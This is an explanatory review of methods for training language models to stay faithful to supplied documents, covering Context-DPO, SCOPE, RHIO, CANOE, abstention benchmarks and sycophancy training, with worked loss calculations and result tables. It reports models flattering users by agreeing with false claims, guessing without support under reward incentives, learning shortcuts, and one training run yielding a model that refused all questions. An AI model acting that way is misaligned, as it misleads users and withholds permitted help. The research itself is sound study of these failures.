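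Another gap is that entity substitution changes the answer but never the sentence around it, so a model can succeed by finding a name of the right type in the right place. Chen and colleagues tested a reader on passages where they changed the verb instead. For example, they edited a passage saying that the Buffalo Bills won their division in 1995 to say that the team did not win, might win or will win. Even when they altered every sentence containing the answer, the reader still gave the original answer 71% of the time for negation and 84% to 87% of the time for the other changes. The reader had no training on altered passages, but training on swapped names wouldn't penalize this mistake.

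Real retrieved text is also messier than the passages in these training sets. Shaier and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small model trained on unaltered passages, on multiple-choice science questions it could answer unaided. Its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 73.0% when the passage supported a different answer, and to 1.0% when the passage also contained distracting words. The distracting words alone lowered accuracy to 4.0%, though the researchers chose them to be as harmful as possible. Models trained on altered passages without such distractions would need a similar test.

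None of these studies trained a model on passages with swapped names and then tested it on fluent false passages written from scratch. The results therefore support only the claim that training on altered passages makes a model much more likely to give the answer in a passage altered the same way, usually with little loss of performance on ordinary ones.

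## How do fine-tuning and preference optimization reward grounded answers?

Most of the training described so far makes one reference answer more probable without singling out any wrong answer. But a model given a document can repeat what it remembers instead of what the document says, add details that the document doesn't contain, or answer when the document has no answer. Other training objectives penalize particular mistakes such as these or score whatever the model writes.

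### One target or a pair of answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a prompt x, here a document and a question, with a reference answer y. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes the whole answer y given x, computed as the product of the answer's token probabilities. Training raises this probability, which lowers the total probability of all other answers.

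Preference optimization trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. An older approach first trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then uses its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

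The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The fraction on the left measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since then, and the fraction on the right does the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero as that number approaches 1. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.

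Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6 before training. The two fractions, each answer's current probability divided by its starting probability, both equal 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.15. The fractions are now 2.5 and 0.25, and the difference between their logarithms is ln 10, or 2.30. With β at 1, σ is 0.909 and the loss falls to 0.095, so moving the answers further apart can reduce it only slightly. With β at 0.1, the loss is still 0.585 and training keeps pushing the two answers apart.

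The loss depends only on this difference. If the preferred answer's probability had fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected answer's from 0.6 to 0.03, the fractions would be 0.5 and 0.05 and the loss would be the same. But the preferred answer would be half as likely, and 87% of the probability would be on other text.

### Building pairs from altered facts

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, applied this loss to knowledge conflicts. They collected 30,295 facts about 5,042 subjects from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). They chose the subjects from the most visited Wikipedia pages to get facts that models probably know.

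GPT-4 then wrote a description of about 100 words for each subject that included the true fact, and software replaced the fact's last element with another of the same type. This is entity substitution applied to newly written text. Bi and colleagues had GPT-4 write the true version first because a model asked to write the false version might ignore or contradict the false fact.

The resulting benchmark, ConFiQA, has three sets of 6,000 questions. One set asks about a single altered fact. The other two require chaining two to four facts, with one fact altered in one set and all of them altered in the other. In an example with every fact altered, the passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and the Bosnian politician Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country.

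Each question has two answers, both built from sentence templates. The "faithful" answer follows the altered facts and ends with Komšić, while the "stubborn" answer follows the real ones and ends with Charles III. DPO uses the faithful answer as preferred and the stubborn answer as rejected.

The edits can be crude. In one printed example, software turned the Indian film *Gully Boy* into an American one but still described it as Hindi-language. The passage reads "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the software treated the word "in" as a form of India's name.

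The table gives the share of answers that matched the altered passage on single-fact questions. Bi and colleagues did not count replies that also gave the original answer or rejected the altered one. The prompt in the third column attributes the passage to Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion.

| Model | Original | "Bob" prompt | SFT on faithful answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
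| Llama2-7B-chat | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

For Llama3-8B, the share of memorized answers fell from 44.3% to 12.7%. On questions with every fact altered, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 21.7% to 48.9%, so more than half still did not follow it. The largest reported improvement, 280% for Qwen2-7B, is an average of the relative gains on the three sets. It is high in large part because the model started from low scores, one of which rose from 10.0 to 54.9. For three of the four models, the prompt about Bob produced about half to two thirds of DPO's gain without any training.

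The gains carried over to Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, where Llama3-8B's score rose from 60.7% to 98.4%. That test is more lenient, however, because it counts replies that contain the substitute even if they also give the original answer. Before training, 60.7% of replies contained the substitute and 69.5% contained the original, so many must have mentioned both.

### Why did supervised fine-tuning barely help?

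SFT on the same faithful answers raised the score by less than two points on every model. Bi and colleagues' brief explanation is that SFT fails to generalize the goal of being faithful, while comparing two answers gives a more robust signal.

The form of the data supports part of this explanation. The two answers to the question about Moore are identical up to the name of the country. The probabilities of these shared words are equal and cancel in the DPO loss, so DPO trains the model only on the words that follow, where the passage and memory differ. SFT also trains the model on the template wording, and it lowers the probability of the memorized answer only by raising that of the faithful one.

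That would make SFT slower, but it doesn't explain why SFT had almost no effect. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with ordinary supervised targets on altered passages, memorized answers nearly disappeared. Once a model gives the faithful answer a probability of 0.95, the memorized one can't have more than 0.05, whatever the objective. The SFT scores hardly moved on four different models, which suggests that the training barely changed the weights, perhaps because it used too few steps or too low a learning rate.

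Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later got a different result in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, where they trained Llama3-8B with SFT on 10,000 examples of their own. Its accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2% to 70.3%, against 72.9% for Context-DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, SFT reached 69.8% and Context-DPO 70.6%. The two methods used different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either, but the SFT results are hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT can't teach faithfulness.

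Baseline scores also differ between the studies. On the single-fact questions, Si and colleagues measured 69.7% for Llama3-8B before any training, the same score Bi and colleagues reported after DPO. Si and colleagues scored more leniently, counting any reply that contained the altered answer, and the prompts may have differed. Improvements within one of these studies are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

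### The rejected answer is the true one

In every pair, Context-DPO trains the model to prefer a false answer over a true one. The rejected answer, called "stubborn," would be correct if someone asked the question without the passage. Like other examples built on altered passages, these pairs are all resistance cases.

Bi and colleagues checked for side effects by testing the models without a document on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Across three ways of scoring, the average change was under one point, although individual scores fell by as much as 2.2 points for Llama2 and 2.0 for Mistral. They conclude that the training improves faithfulness without affecting what the model can produce from memory.

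The check supports that conclusion, at least for this kind of question. It contains no documents, so it can't show how the model treats false ones. Testing whether such training makes a model easier to deceive requires misleading context.

Bi and colleagues also found that the learned habit carried over to MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions. Each prompt included a false statement for the model to adopt, such as that Nissan is located in China. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 82.5% after DPO. They call this a test of instruction following, but it measures whether a model accepts a stated fact.

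### Rejected answers that resemble real mistakes

Swapping one name produces a clear conflict, but long answers and summaries usually fail in less obvious ways. Suppose a medical table lists antibiotics as the treatment for a man with pneumonia, and the model writes that he received amoxicillin. Amoxicillin is a common treatment and may be what he took, but it isn't in the table. A training pair for this kind of error needs a rejected answer that is fluent and mostly right.

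*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) generates ungrounded answers without human labels. It fine-tunes a model on half of a dataset, then uses it to write answers for the other half. Each token is drawn at random from either this model, which is given the context, or the original pretrained model, which isn't. The resulting text is fluent, but the pretrained model's typical output replaces some of the content. DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the dataset's reference answer over this mixture.

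Training worked best when 40% to 60% of the tokens in the rejected text came from the model without context. If the share is low, the rejected text is nearly as good as the reference, and the model lowers the probability of both. The DPO loss permits this, and Duong and colleagues saw repetitive text and falling scores when it happened. If the share is high, the rejected text hardly relates to the context, so the model can already tell it from the reference and learns very little.

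On XSum news summaries, SCOPE raised Llama2-7B's AlignScore, an automatic estimate of agreement with the source, from 56.3 to 65.1, while CAD reached 57.6. On summaries of medical articles, SCOPE reached 58.2, compared with 46.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and 52.7 for CAD. On XSum, however, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues attribute the drop to ROUGE's weakness as a measure and to the model moving away from the patterns of standard fine-tuning.

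Five people also compared 125 table descriptions produced by SCOPE and by ordinary fine-tuning. They judged SCOPE's more faithful in 40.0% of cases and those from ordinary fine-tuning more faithful in 15.2%, with ties in the rest. The sample is small, but GPT-4 gave similar proportions on the same dataset.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, generate unfaithful answers by disabling parts of one model instead of mixing two models. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who proposed attention-guided decoding.) Their method, RHIO, switches off 100 retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy from the context and that DeCoRe also targets. Switching off more retrieval heads in Llama-2 models made long answers less faithful, while switching off random other heads made no significant difference.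 They also sorted the resulting errors by hand and found a mix of error types similar to that of the model's natural errors.

RHIO doesn't use DPO. Each training answer begins with a marker for faithful text, m⁺, or for unfaithful text, m⁻, and the model learns to write both kinds:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m^+, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid m^-, x)$$

At inference, the model runs once with each marker, and CAD's formula combines the logits. The run with the faithful marker replaces CAD's run with the document, and the run with the unfaithful marker replaces the run without it. The contrast strength is 0.2.

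Huang and colleagues tested it on GroundBench, which has five sets of questions that need paragraph-length answers, with documents that contain enough information to answer them. MiniCheck, an automatic checker, judged whether the documents supported each statement in an answer.

| Training and decoding | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on faithful answers | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Both kinds of answer, ordinary decoding | 80.0 | 80.4 |
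| Both kinds of answer, contrastive decoding | 82.4 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o scored 82.3. Most of the gain comes from training on unfaithful answers and remains without the second run. The faithful answers covered fewer of the reference claims on questions from a forum for simple explanations, where the 7B model's coverage fell from 47.9% to 42.1%. However, human graders of 200 answers rated the 13B model's completeness at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for SFT and 4.2 for GPT-4o.

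In the same setup, preference optimization with rejected answers made by replacing names or altering relations improved only marginally on SFT. This suggests that swapping names, which suits short questions, teaches a model little about the errors in long answers. The RHIO experiments all used Llama-2 models, and none included documents that lack the answer.

### Rewards that software can check

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a written answer to imitate or reject. The model writes several answers itself, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Si and colleagues call their version CANOE. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which maximizes

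$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

G is the number of answers to one question. The advantage A_i measures how far answer i's reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The ratio w_i compares the answer's current probability with its probability before the update, and the clip limits how much changing this ratio can improve the objective in a single update. The last term discourages the model from drifting from its starting point.

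Suppose four answers earn rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst one less likely, and has no direct effect on the other two.

Si and colleagues built 10,000 training items by taking about 30,000 triples from Wikidata and having GPT-4o write passages and questions around them. Some items state the answer plainly, while others require several steps, include unrelated passages, or contain a false fact. The correct answer is always the last element of a triple, so software can check it by exact match.

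Rewarding only short answers taught the model to copy pieces of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. CANOE therefore makes the model write its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. The model earns one point for a correct short answer, one for the right format, and one if it can still find the correct short answer when its own long answer replaces the passage.

This last check takes little compute but can miss unsupported statements. If a passage says that Super Mario comes from Japan, a long answer that adds an invented release date would still lead to "Japan" and earn the point. Even so, the results on summaries suggest that the training reduces unsupported statements.

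The table compares methods that Si and colleagues ran on Llama3-8B. FaithEval pairs multiple-choice questions with passages that contradict common knowledge. The column for retrieved passages gives the average score on four question sets in which the search results may be noisy or lack the answer. The XSum score is the share of summaries in which MiniCheck found no unsupported statement.

| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | Retrieved passages | XSum |
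|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 |
| SFT on CANOE's data | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 |
| SCOPE, trained on summaries | 64.6 | 55.7 | 46.2 | 70.3 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 |

Context-DPO improved on altered passages like those it was trained on but lost 14.5 points on FaithEval, which also rewards following a false passage but uses a different format. SFT lost more than half of its accuracy on retrieved passages. These drops are the main reasons to doubt that training on one format teaches a general skill. CANOE improved on every benchmark, although its lead on ConFiQA is partly due to the similarity between ConFiQA and CANOE's training data, which both come from Wikidata triples and include altered facts.

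The altered passages account for only part of that gain. Training raised average accuracy on the short-answer tasks from 51.9% to 73.1%. When Si and colleagues replaced the altered passages in the training set with accurate ones, accuracy still rose to 67.8%, three quarters of the full gain. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that clean examples alone make a model considerably more faithful.

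*Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, both from early 2026, continue in this direction. As their titles indicate, they apply reinforcement learning to the individual steps of a model's reasoning. Work on abstention has also adopted GRPO.

### When the document has no answer

A faithful model should also decline to answer when the context doesn't contain the answer. Most tests measure this on a separate set of questions, so a model could do well by recognizing the type of question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs two contexts with the same question, and its benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 such pairs.

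For questions that require several passages, they replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For single-passage questions and for ConFiQA, a language model rewrote the text to remove the key information, and two graduate students discarded rewrites that still supported an answer. The prompt tells the model to use only the context and to say "I don't know" if the context is insufficient.

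A model over-answers when it answers from the insufficient context, and over-abstains when it declines despite having the evidence. The strict score counts a pair only if the model answers correctly with the evidence and declines without it.

Zhang and colleagues report results for 39 models, though 12 of these are Qwen models that appear twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. By their count, 35 of the 39 answer questions that lack evidence more often than they decline questions that have it, though the averages in their table give 34. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% of the questions that lacked evidence and declined 8.7% of those that had it, while Olmo 3 7B answered 12.2% and declined 48.4%.

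Reasoning often increased over-answering. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, over-answered 27.9% of the time without reasoning and 56.6% with it. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, and with reasoning it had the best strict score, 64.4%.

Some of these unsupported answers were correct, so they must have come from memory or a lucky guess. Within most model families, the share of such answers rose with size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers encourages models to answer without support, because it commonly treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If abstaining and being wrong both get zero reward, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

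The benchmark also tests a newer model on ConFiQA, which was originally tested on models from 2023 and 2024. Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of the questions correctly from the unaltered passages but only 42.1% from the altered ones, even though the prompt told it to use only the passage. By contrast, the closed chat models that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted nearly every one-sentence claim. ConFiQA's altered passages retain details that contradict the edit, such as a mention of Mumbai's streets in a passage about an American film, which may make a model less likely to accept them.

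### Shortcuts in abstention training

Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models with GRPO. With sufficient context, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. With insufficient context, an abstention earned +1 and any answer −1. Under these rewards, a model that always answers correctly when the context is sufficient should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure that it has sufficient context. If it would answer correctly only half the time with sufficient context, the threshold rises to about 57%.

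The experiment varied the sources of the two kinds of context. The table gives the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B on questions that need several passages (multi-hop) and questions that need one (single-hop).

| Training data | Multi-hop, over-answers | Multi-hop, over-abstains | Single-hop, over-answers | Single-hop, over-abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient context only for multi-hop, insufficient only for single-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
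| The reverse | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both kinds of context for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

When the insufficient contexts in the training data always came from multi-hop questions, the model learned to use the type of question to decide whether to answer. It declined 95.6% of multi-hop questions even when the passages held the answer. It would still have scored near-perfectly on a test that used the same sources as the training data. Training on each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context removes this shortcut, because the type of question no longer predicts the right response.

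Although the paired training used only accurate passages, it also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on altered ConFiQA passages from 29.6% to 47.0%. Training worked best with equal amounts of sufficient and insufficient context. With only insufficient contexts, the strict score fell to zero. With only sufficient ones, both Llama models answered every question that lacked evidence.

### The cost to other abilities

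Zhang and colleagues conclude that paired training leaves general abilities intact. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 76.9 to 77.8 and Qwen3-4B's from 82.8 to 83.6.

However, paired training lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 34.9 to 31.0. The model also scored about 31 when trained only on insufficient contexts, but 35.7 when trained only on sufficient ones. The Llama models show a similar but smaller trend. The scores probably drop because a model trained to say "I don't know" sometimes says it when a question comes without a document and the model must answer from memory.

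*Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, got worse at following instructions after further training on tasks that require answers grounded in a document. Instruction tuning also made LLaMA-7B less faithful. The way instruction following was measured helps explain the contrast with PFaithBench. IFEval checks constraints that software can verify, whereas *Dancing in Chains* used open-ended instructions, for which the quality of the whole reply matters.

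Training on short answers may cause much of the damage to long ones. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, GPT-4o rated the model's long answers 23.5, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 after training with all of CANOE's rewards. The model became more accurate on short-answer questions but lost the ability to write a full reply.

The usual approach is to mix grounded tasks with general instructions in the training data, but *Dancing in Chains* found that this fell well short of improving grounding and instruction following together. Its method, RESET, samples new answers from a model and fine-tunes the model further on the best ones. RESET clearly outperformed mixing, and did even better with a third as much data of higher quality.

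## How are models trained to resist irrelevant or false context?

Most of the training described so far teaches a model to follow its context. Other methods teach it to resist bad context, and the training depends on what is wrong with that context. A careful reader can usually tell from the two texts alone when a passage doesn't answer the question, but a false passage may look just like a true one. A user who insists on a false answer often offers no evidence. All of this training can go too far and make the model ignore useful passages or reject true corrections, and a test that contains only bad context won't detect the problem.

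### Passages that do not answer the question

Without search results, Llama-2-13B correctly answered who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*, but it got the question wrong when its prompt included a search result about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) tests two remedies for errors like this.

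One method filters the language model's answers without changing the model. The model answers the question twice, once with the passage and once without it. A much smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another (entailment), checks whether the passage implies the answer that used it. If the estimated probability is at least 0.5, the software keeps that answer; otherwise it keeps the answer from memory.

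The filter worked well against random passages, which came from searches for other questions. On Natural Questions, it raised exact match from 22.0% to 29.4%, close to the 29.6% the model scored with no passage. But it also discarded useful passages. With the top search result, it lowered exact match from 40.6% to 37.0%. On 2WikiMQA, a set of multi-step questions, it cut F1 from 53.1 to 39.0. The model scored 32.0 without a passage, so the filter removed about two thirds of the gain from searching.

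To find out why, Yoran and colleagues read cases in which the filter gave a low entailment probability but the passage had helped. In about half of them, the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was right but the passage didn't directly imply it. The language model had probably combined the passage with knowledge from its training, and an entailment filter discards passages that help in this way.

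The other remedy was fine-tuning on a mix of passages. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 questions from each of three question sets. They paired each question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, chosen with equal probability, and always used the true answer as the target. The table compares this with training on top results only, using exact match for Natural Questions and F1 for 2WikiMQA.

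| Passage at test time | Natural Questions, top results only | Natural Questions, mix | 2WikiMQA, top results only | 2WikiMQA, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 46.3 | 45.7 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Low-ranked result | 38.2 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| Random | 31.4 | 33.8 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

With random passages, the model trained on the mix scored about as well as one trained and tested without passages (34.1 and 42.2). It also used good passages about as well as the model trained only on top results, so there is little sign that it learned to ignore useful context. This robustness carried over less well to new questions. On Bamboogle, another multi-step set, a model trained on the other two multi-step sets scored 43.6 with random passages, while the untrained model scored 47.4 with none. This gap is uncertain because Bamboogle has only about 120 questions.

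Training toward the true answer when the passage is useless can teach a model to ignore its passages, so Li and colleagues use the model's own answer as the target in those cases. Yoran and colleagues reduced the risk by dropping single-step questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer unaided, though they note that this doesn't guarantee that Llama, a much smaller model, knows the answers to the rest. They also used so few examples that the model may have had little chance to learn to ignore its passages.

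Later work, *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025), trains models to judge several documents at once. It gave two small models five documents per question and trained them both to label each document as helpful, on topic but unhelpful, irrelevant, or false, and to give the true answer even when some or all of the documents were defective. When all five documents were random, exact match for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 7.1% to 28.2%, slightly above the 26.5% it scored without documents before this training. Exact match rose from 16.9% to 31.1% when all five were on topic but low-ranked, and from 43.8% to 48.4% on ordinary search results. Tu and colleagues didn't compare their method with Yoran's fine-tuning, so these figures don't show how much the labelling task adds beyond training on a simple mix of passages. In both studies the model always has to answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues' paired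 training, described earlier, teaches it to decline.

### Passages that state a falsehood

Tu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write the false documents. The model first invented a misleading answer of the same type as the true one, then rewrote each retrieved document so that everything about the true answer referred to the false one. In their example, the Pink Floyd song "Time" moves from *The Dark Side of the Moon* to *Wish You Were Here*. The rewritten documents should read more naturally than ones with only the names swapped, although a model this small may leave traces of the original.

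Training rewarded the true answer, even though the prompt's instruction was to answer from the documents. Training on the labelling task alone would not have taught the model to answer questions, so Tu and colleagues added ordinary questions with unaltered documents. The table gives exact-match scores for Llama-3.2-3B after training on each task alone and on both.

| Documents at test time | Untrained | True answers from defective documents | Labelling, plus ordinary questions | Both tasks |
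|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search results | 43.8 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| Each document false with probability 0.4 | 32.8 | 39.9 | 41.3 | 44.2 |
| All documents false | 9.0 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 33.8 |

The second column shows the opposite error. Training only on defective documents more than tripled the score when every document was false. But on the original search results, the model scored slightly lower than before training and 7 points lower than the model also trained on ordinary questions. Combining the tasks recovered most of that loss. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern.

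The trained model scored 33.8% when all documents were false but only 28.2% with random documents, so the false documents seem to have helped it. Neeman and colleagues similarly found that true details around a swapped name helped T5 recall the original answer. The rewriting may also have left the right answer in some documents, where the model could have read it. When each document is false with probability 0.4, all five are false only about 1% of the time, so the model can usually compare false documents with true ones, which is easier than facing a single false document.

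Tu and colleagues also made the test documents the same way as the training documents and took the questions from the same three datasets, so the results don't show whether the model would resist a falsehood that a person wrote or one that comes with arguments. Chen and colleagues' calibrator was nearly perfect on swapped names and nearly useless on real disagreements, which is a reason to doubt that Tu and colleagues' model would. The score on original search results pools questions the model could answer unaided with questions it couldn't, so it could hide a loss on correction cases.

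*Finetune-RAG* (2025) gives the model a true and a fictitious document and trains it to answer from the true one alone. It reports substantially better factual accuracy. But the training always supplies a true document, so the model learns to choose between documents and gets no practice with a false document on its own.

### Users who insist

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views even when they are wrong. A user's claim is part of the model's context, so sycophancy may be a response to context as well as the bid for approval it is often described as. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same false claims, attributed to different sources. The models followed a claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than to the user. Whether the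 user would see the answer made little difference. If sycophancy is mainly a response to context, training against it is largely training models to resist weakly supported context.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested whether models would agree with a user about plainly false sums. All but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected sums such as "1 + 1 = 956446" almost every time when the user gave no opinion. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

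To train models not to defer to a user's opinion, Wei and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, regardless of whether it was true. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so a model that always sides with the user, or always opposes the user, gets about half of these examples wrong.

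They also removed from the training data every claim that the model got wrong when the prompt included no user opinion. They reasoned that a model that can't judge a claim would otherwise learn to answer at random. Flan-PaLM-62B behaved erratically without this filter and was nearly perfect on the sums with it. After training, the models repeated users' opinions on questions with no right answer 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The smallest model began agreeing with all the false sums, but the others rejected them almost every time.

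Wei and colleagues' addition test used only incorrect sums, so a model that rejected every sum would have had a perfect score. They also tried testing correct sums, but the models couldn't reliably recognize them even without an opinion in the prompt. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites Wei's work as evidence that such training makes models reject true statements from users, but Wei's experiments can't show whether it does.

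There is a reason to expect it, though. The filter kept only claims that the model already judged correctly, so the data includes cases where the user is wrong and cases where the user agrees with the model, but none where the user corrects the model's mistake. A model can therefore get a perfect score on this data by ignoring the user.

### Why training on resistance alone makes a model stubborn

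Suppose the model's own answer is right in a share r of the training examples and the other party's answer is right in the rest. Suppose also that the model keeps its own answer with a fixed probability k, without considering what the other party wrote. Its average loss is

$$-r\ln k - (1-r)\ln(1-k)$$

which is smallest when k = r. If r is 1, the loss falls to zero as k approaches 1, and the model gains nothing by weighing the claim. If r is 0.9, the best fixed habit is to keep the answer 90% of the time, for a loss of 0.325. At r = 0.5, no fixed habit gets below 0.693, so only a model that can tell good corrections from bad ones can improve further. This is the reason altered copies worked for Longpre and colleagues, applied to a conversation.

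The opposite error follows from the same formula when r is 0. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training data in which users give correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems and the model confirms them. A model trained on this data also learns to confirm wrong answers.

### Rewarding both resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, train on both kinds of case. Two small models debate TriviaQA questions for up to four turns. Prompts tell the speaker to use logic, emotion or credibility, and tell the listener to be receptive or resistant. Each prompt produces a separate reply, so a debate branches into a tree. Each reply y gets the score

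$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the replies that follow it. A reply that holds to the right answer and leads to two more right answers, with nothing after them, scores 3. One that gives in and leads to only wrong answers scores 0. The higher-scoring of two alternative replies becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair.

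Most of the resulting pairs rewarded resistance, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some until the two kinds were balanced. They call training on the balanced pairs persuasion-balanced training. For comparison, they trained other models on only the resistance pairs. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of right answers the model kept under pressure, and the second is the percentage of wrong answers it corrected when the other party was right.

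| Model | Untrained | Resistance only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3 / 65.6 | 64.7 / 22.4 | 53.0 / 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 / 59.2 | 54.7 / 19.4 | 61.7 / 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 / 61.5 | 50.7 / 13.7 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

After training only for resistance, the models failed to accept about 78% to 86% of true corrections. The two smaller models show stubbornness most clearly, because they became more resistant but less able to accept corrections. The 70B model got worse at both, partly because some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions.

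Balanced training raised the combined score for every model, but most of the gain came from better resistance. The trained models still failed to accept 31% to 41% of true corrections, compared with 34% to 41% before training when the untrained figures are averaged over the same three random seeds. Mistral-7B's acceptance fell by 6 points, although results varied by about that much between runs. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues nevertheless state that balanced training consistently improves both resistance and acceptance.

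The resistance carried over to other kinds of pressure. When an adversary argued for false answers over several rounds on questions from other datasets, the 70B model adopted 60.8% of them before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resistance-only training. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% before training, but held steady at about 73% after balanced training and about 44% after resistance-only training. These tests contain no true corrections, so they would have made resistance-only training look better than it is.

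Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also predicted, with 95.9% accuracy, whether the trained Llama 3.1 8B would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave its own answer and the proposed one. Adding either side's apparent confidence barely improved the prediction. The model therefore seems to compare how plausible the two answers are according to its memory. This works when its memory is good enough to recognize the right answer, as it often is for trivia. It should work less well for a true correction to which the model gives a low probability, such as a recent event, or for a falsehood that sounds likely.

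### Later training against sycophancy

SMART, a method from Beigi and colleagues, rewards the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It searches over many possible lines of reasoning and credits each step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the answer. If a step moves two candidate answers from equal odds to 90% and 10%, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the step earns credit for the difference. As the paper approximates it, this credit would be the same if the 90% went to the wrong answer, so only the reward for a correct final answer favors correct answers over wrong ones. Beigi and colleagues report improvements in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4%.

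They fault earlier methods for producing models that defend wrong answers. But the user is wrong in both situations that define their training problem, either challenging a correct answer or asking a question that contains an error. In both, the model earns the reward by sticking to the correct answer it already has or could recall, so these cases alone can't teach it to accept a true correction.

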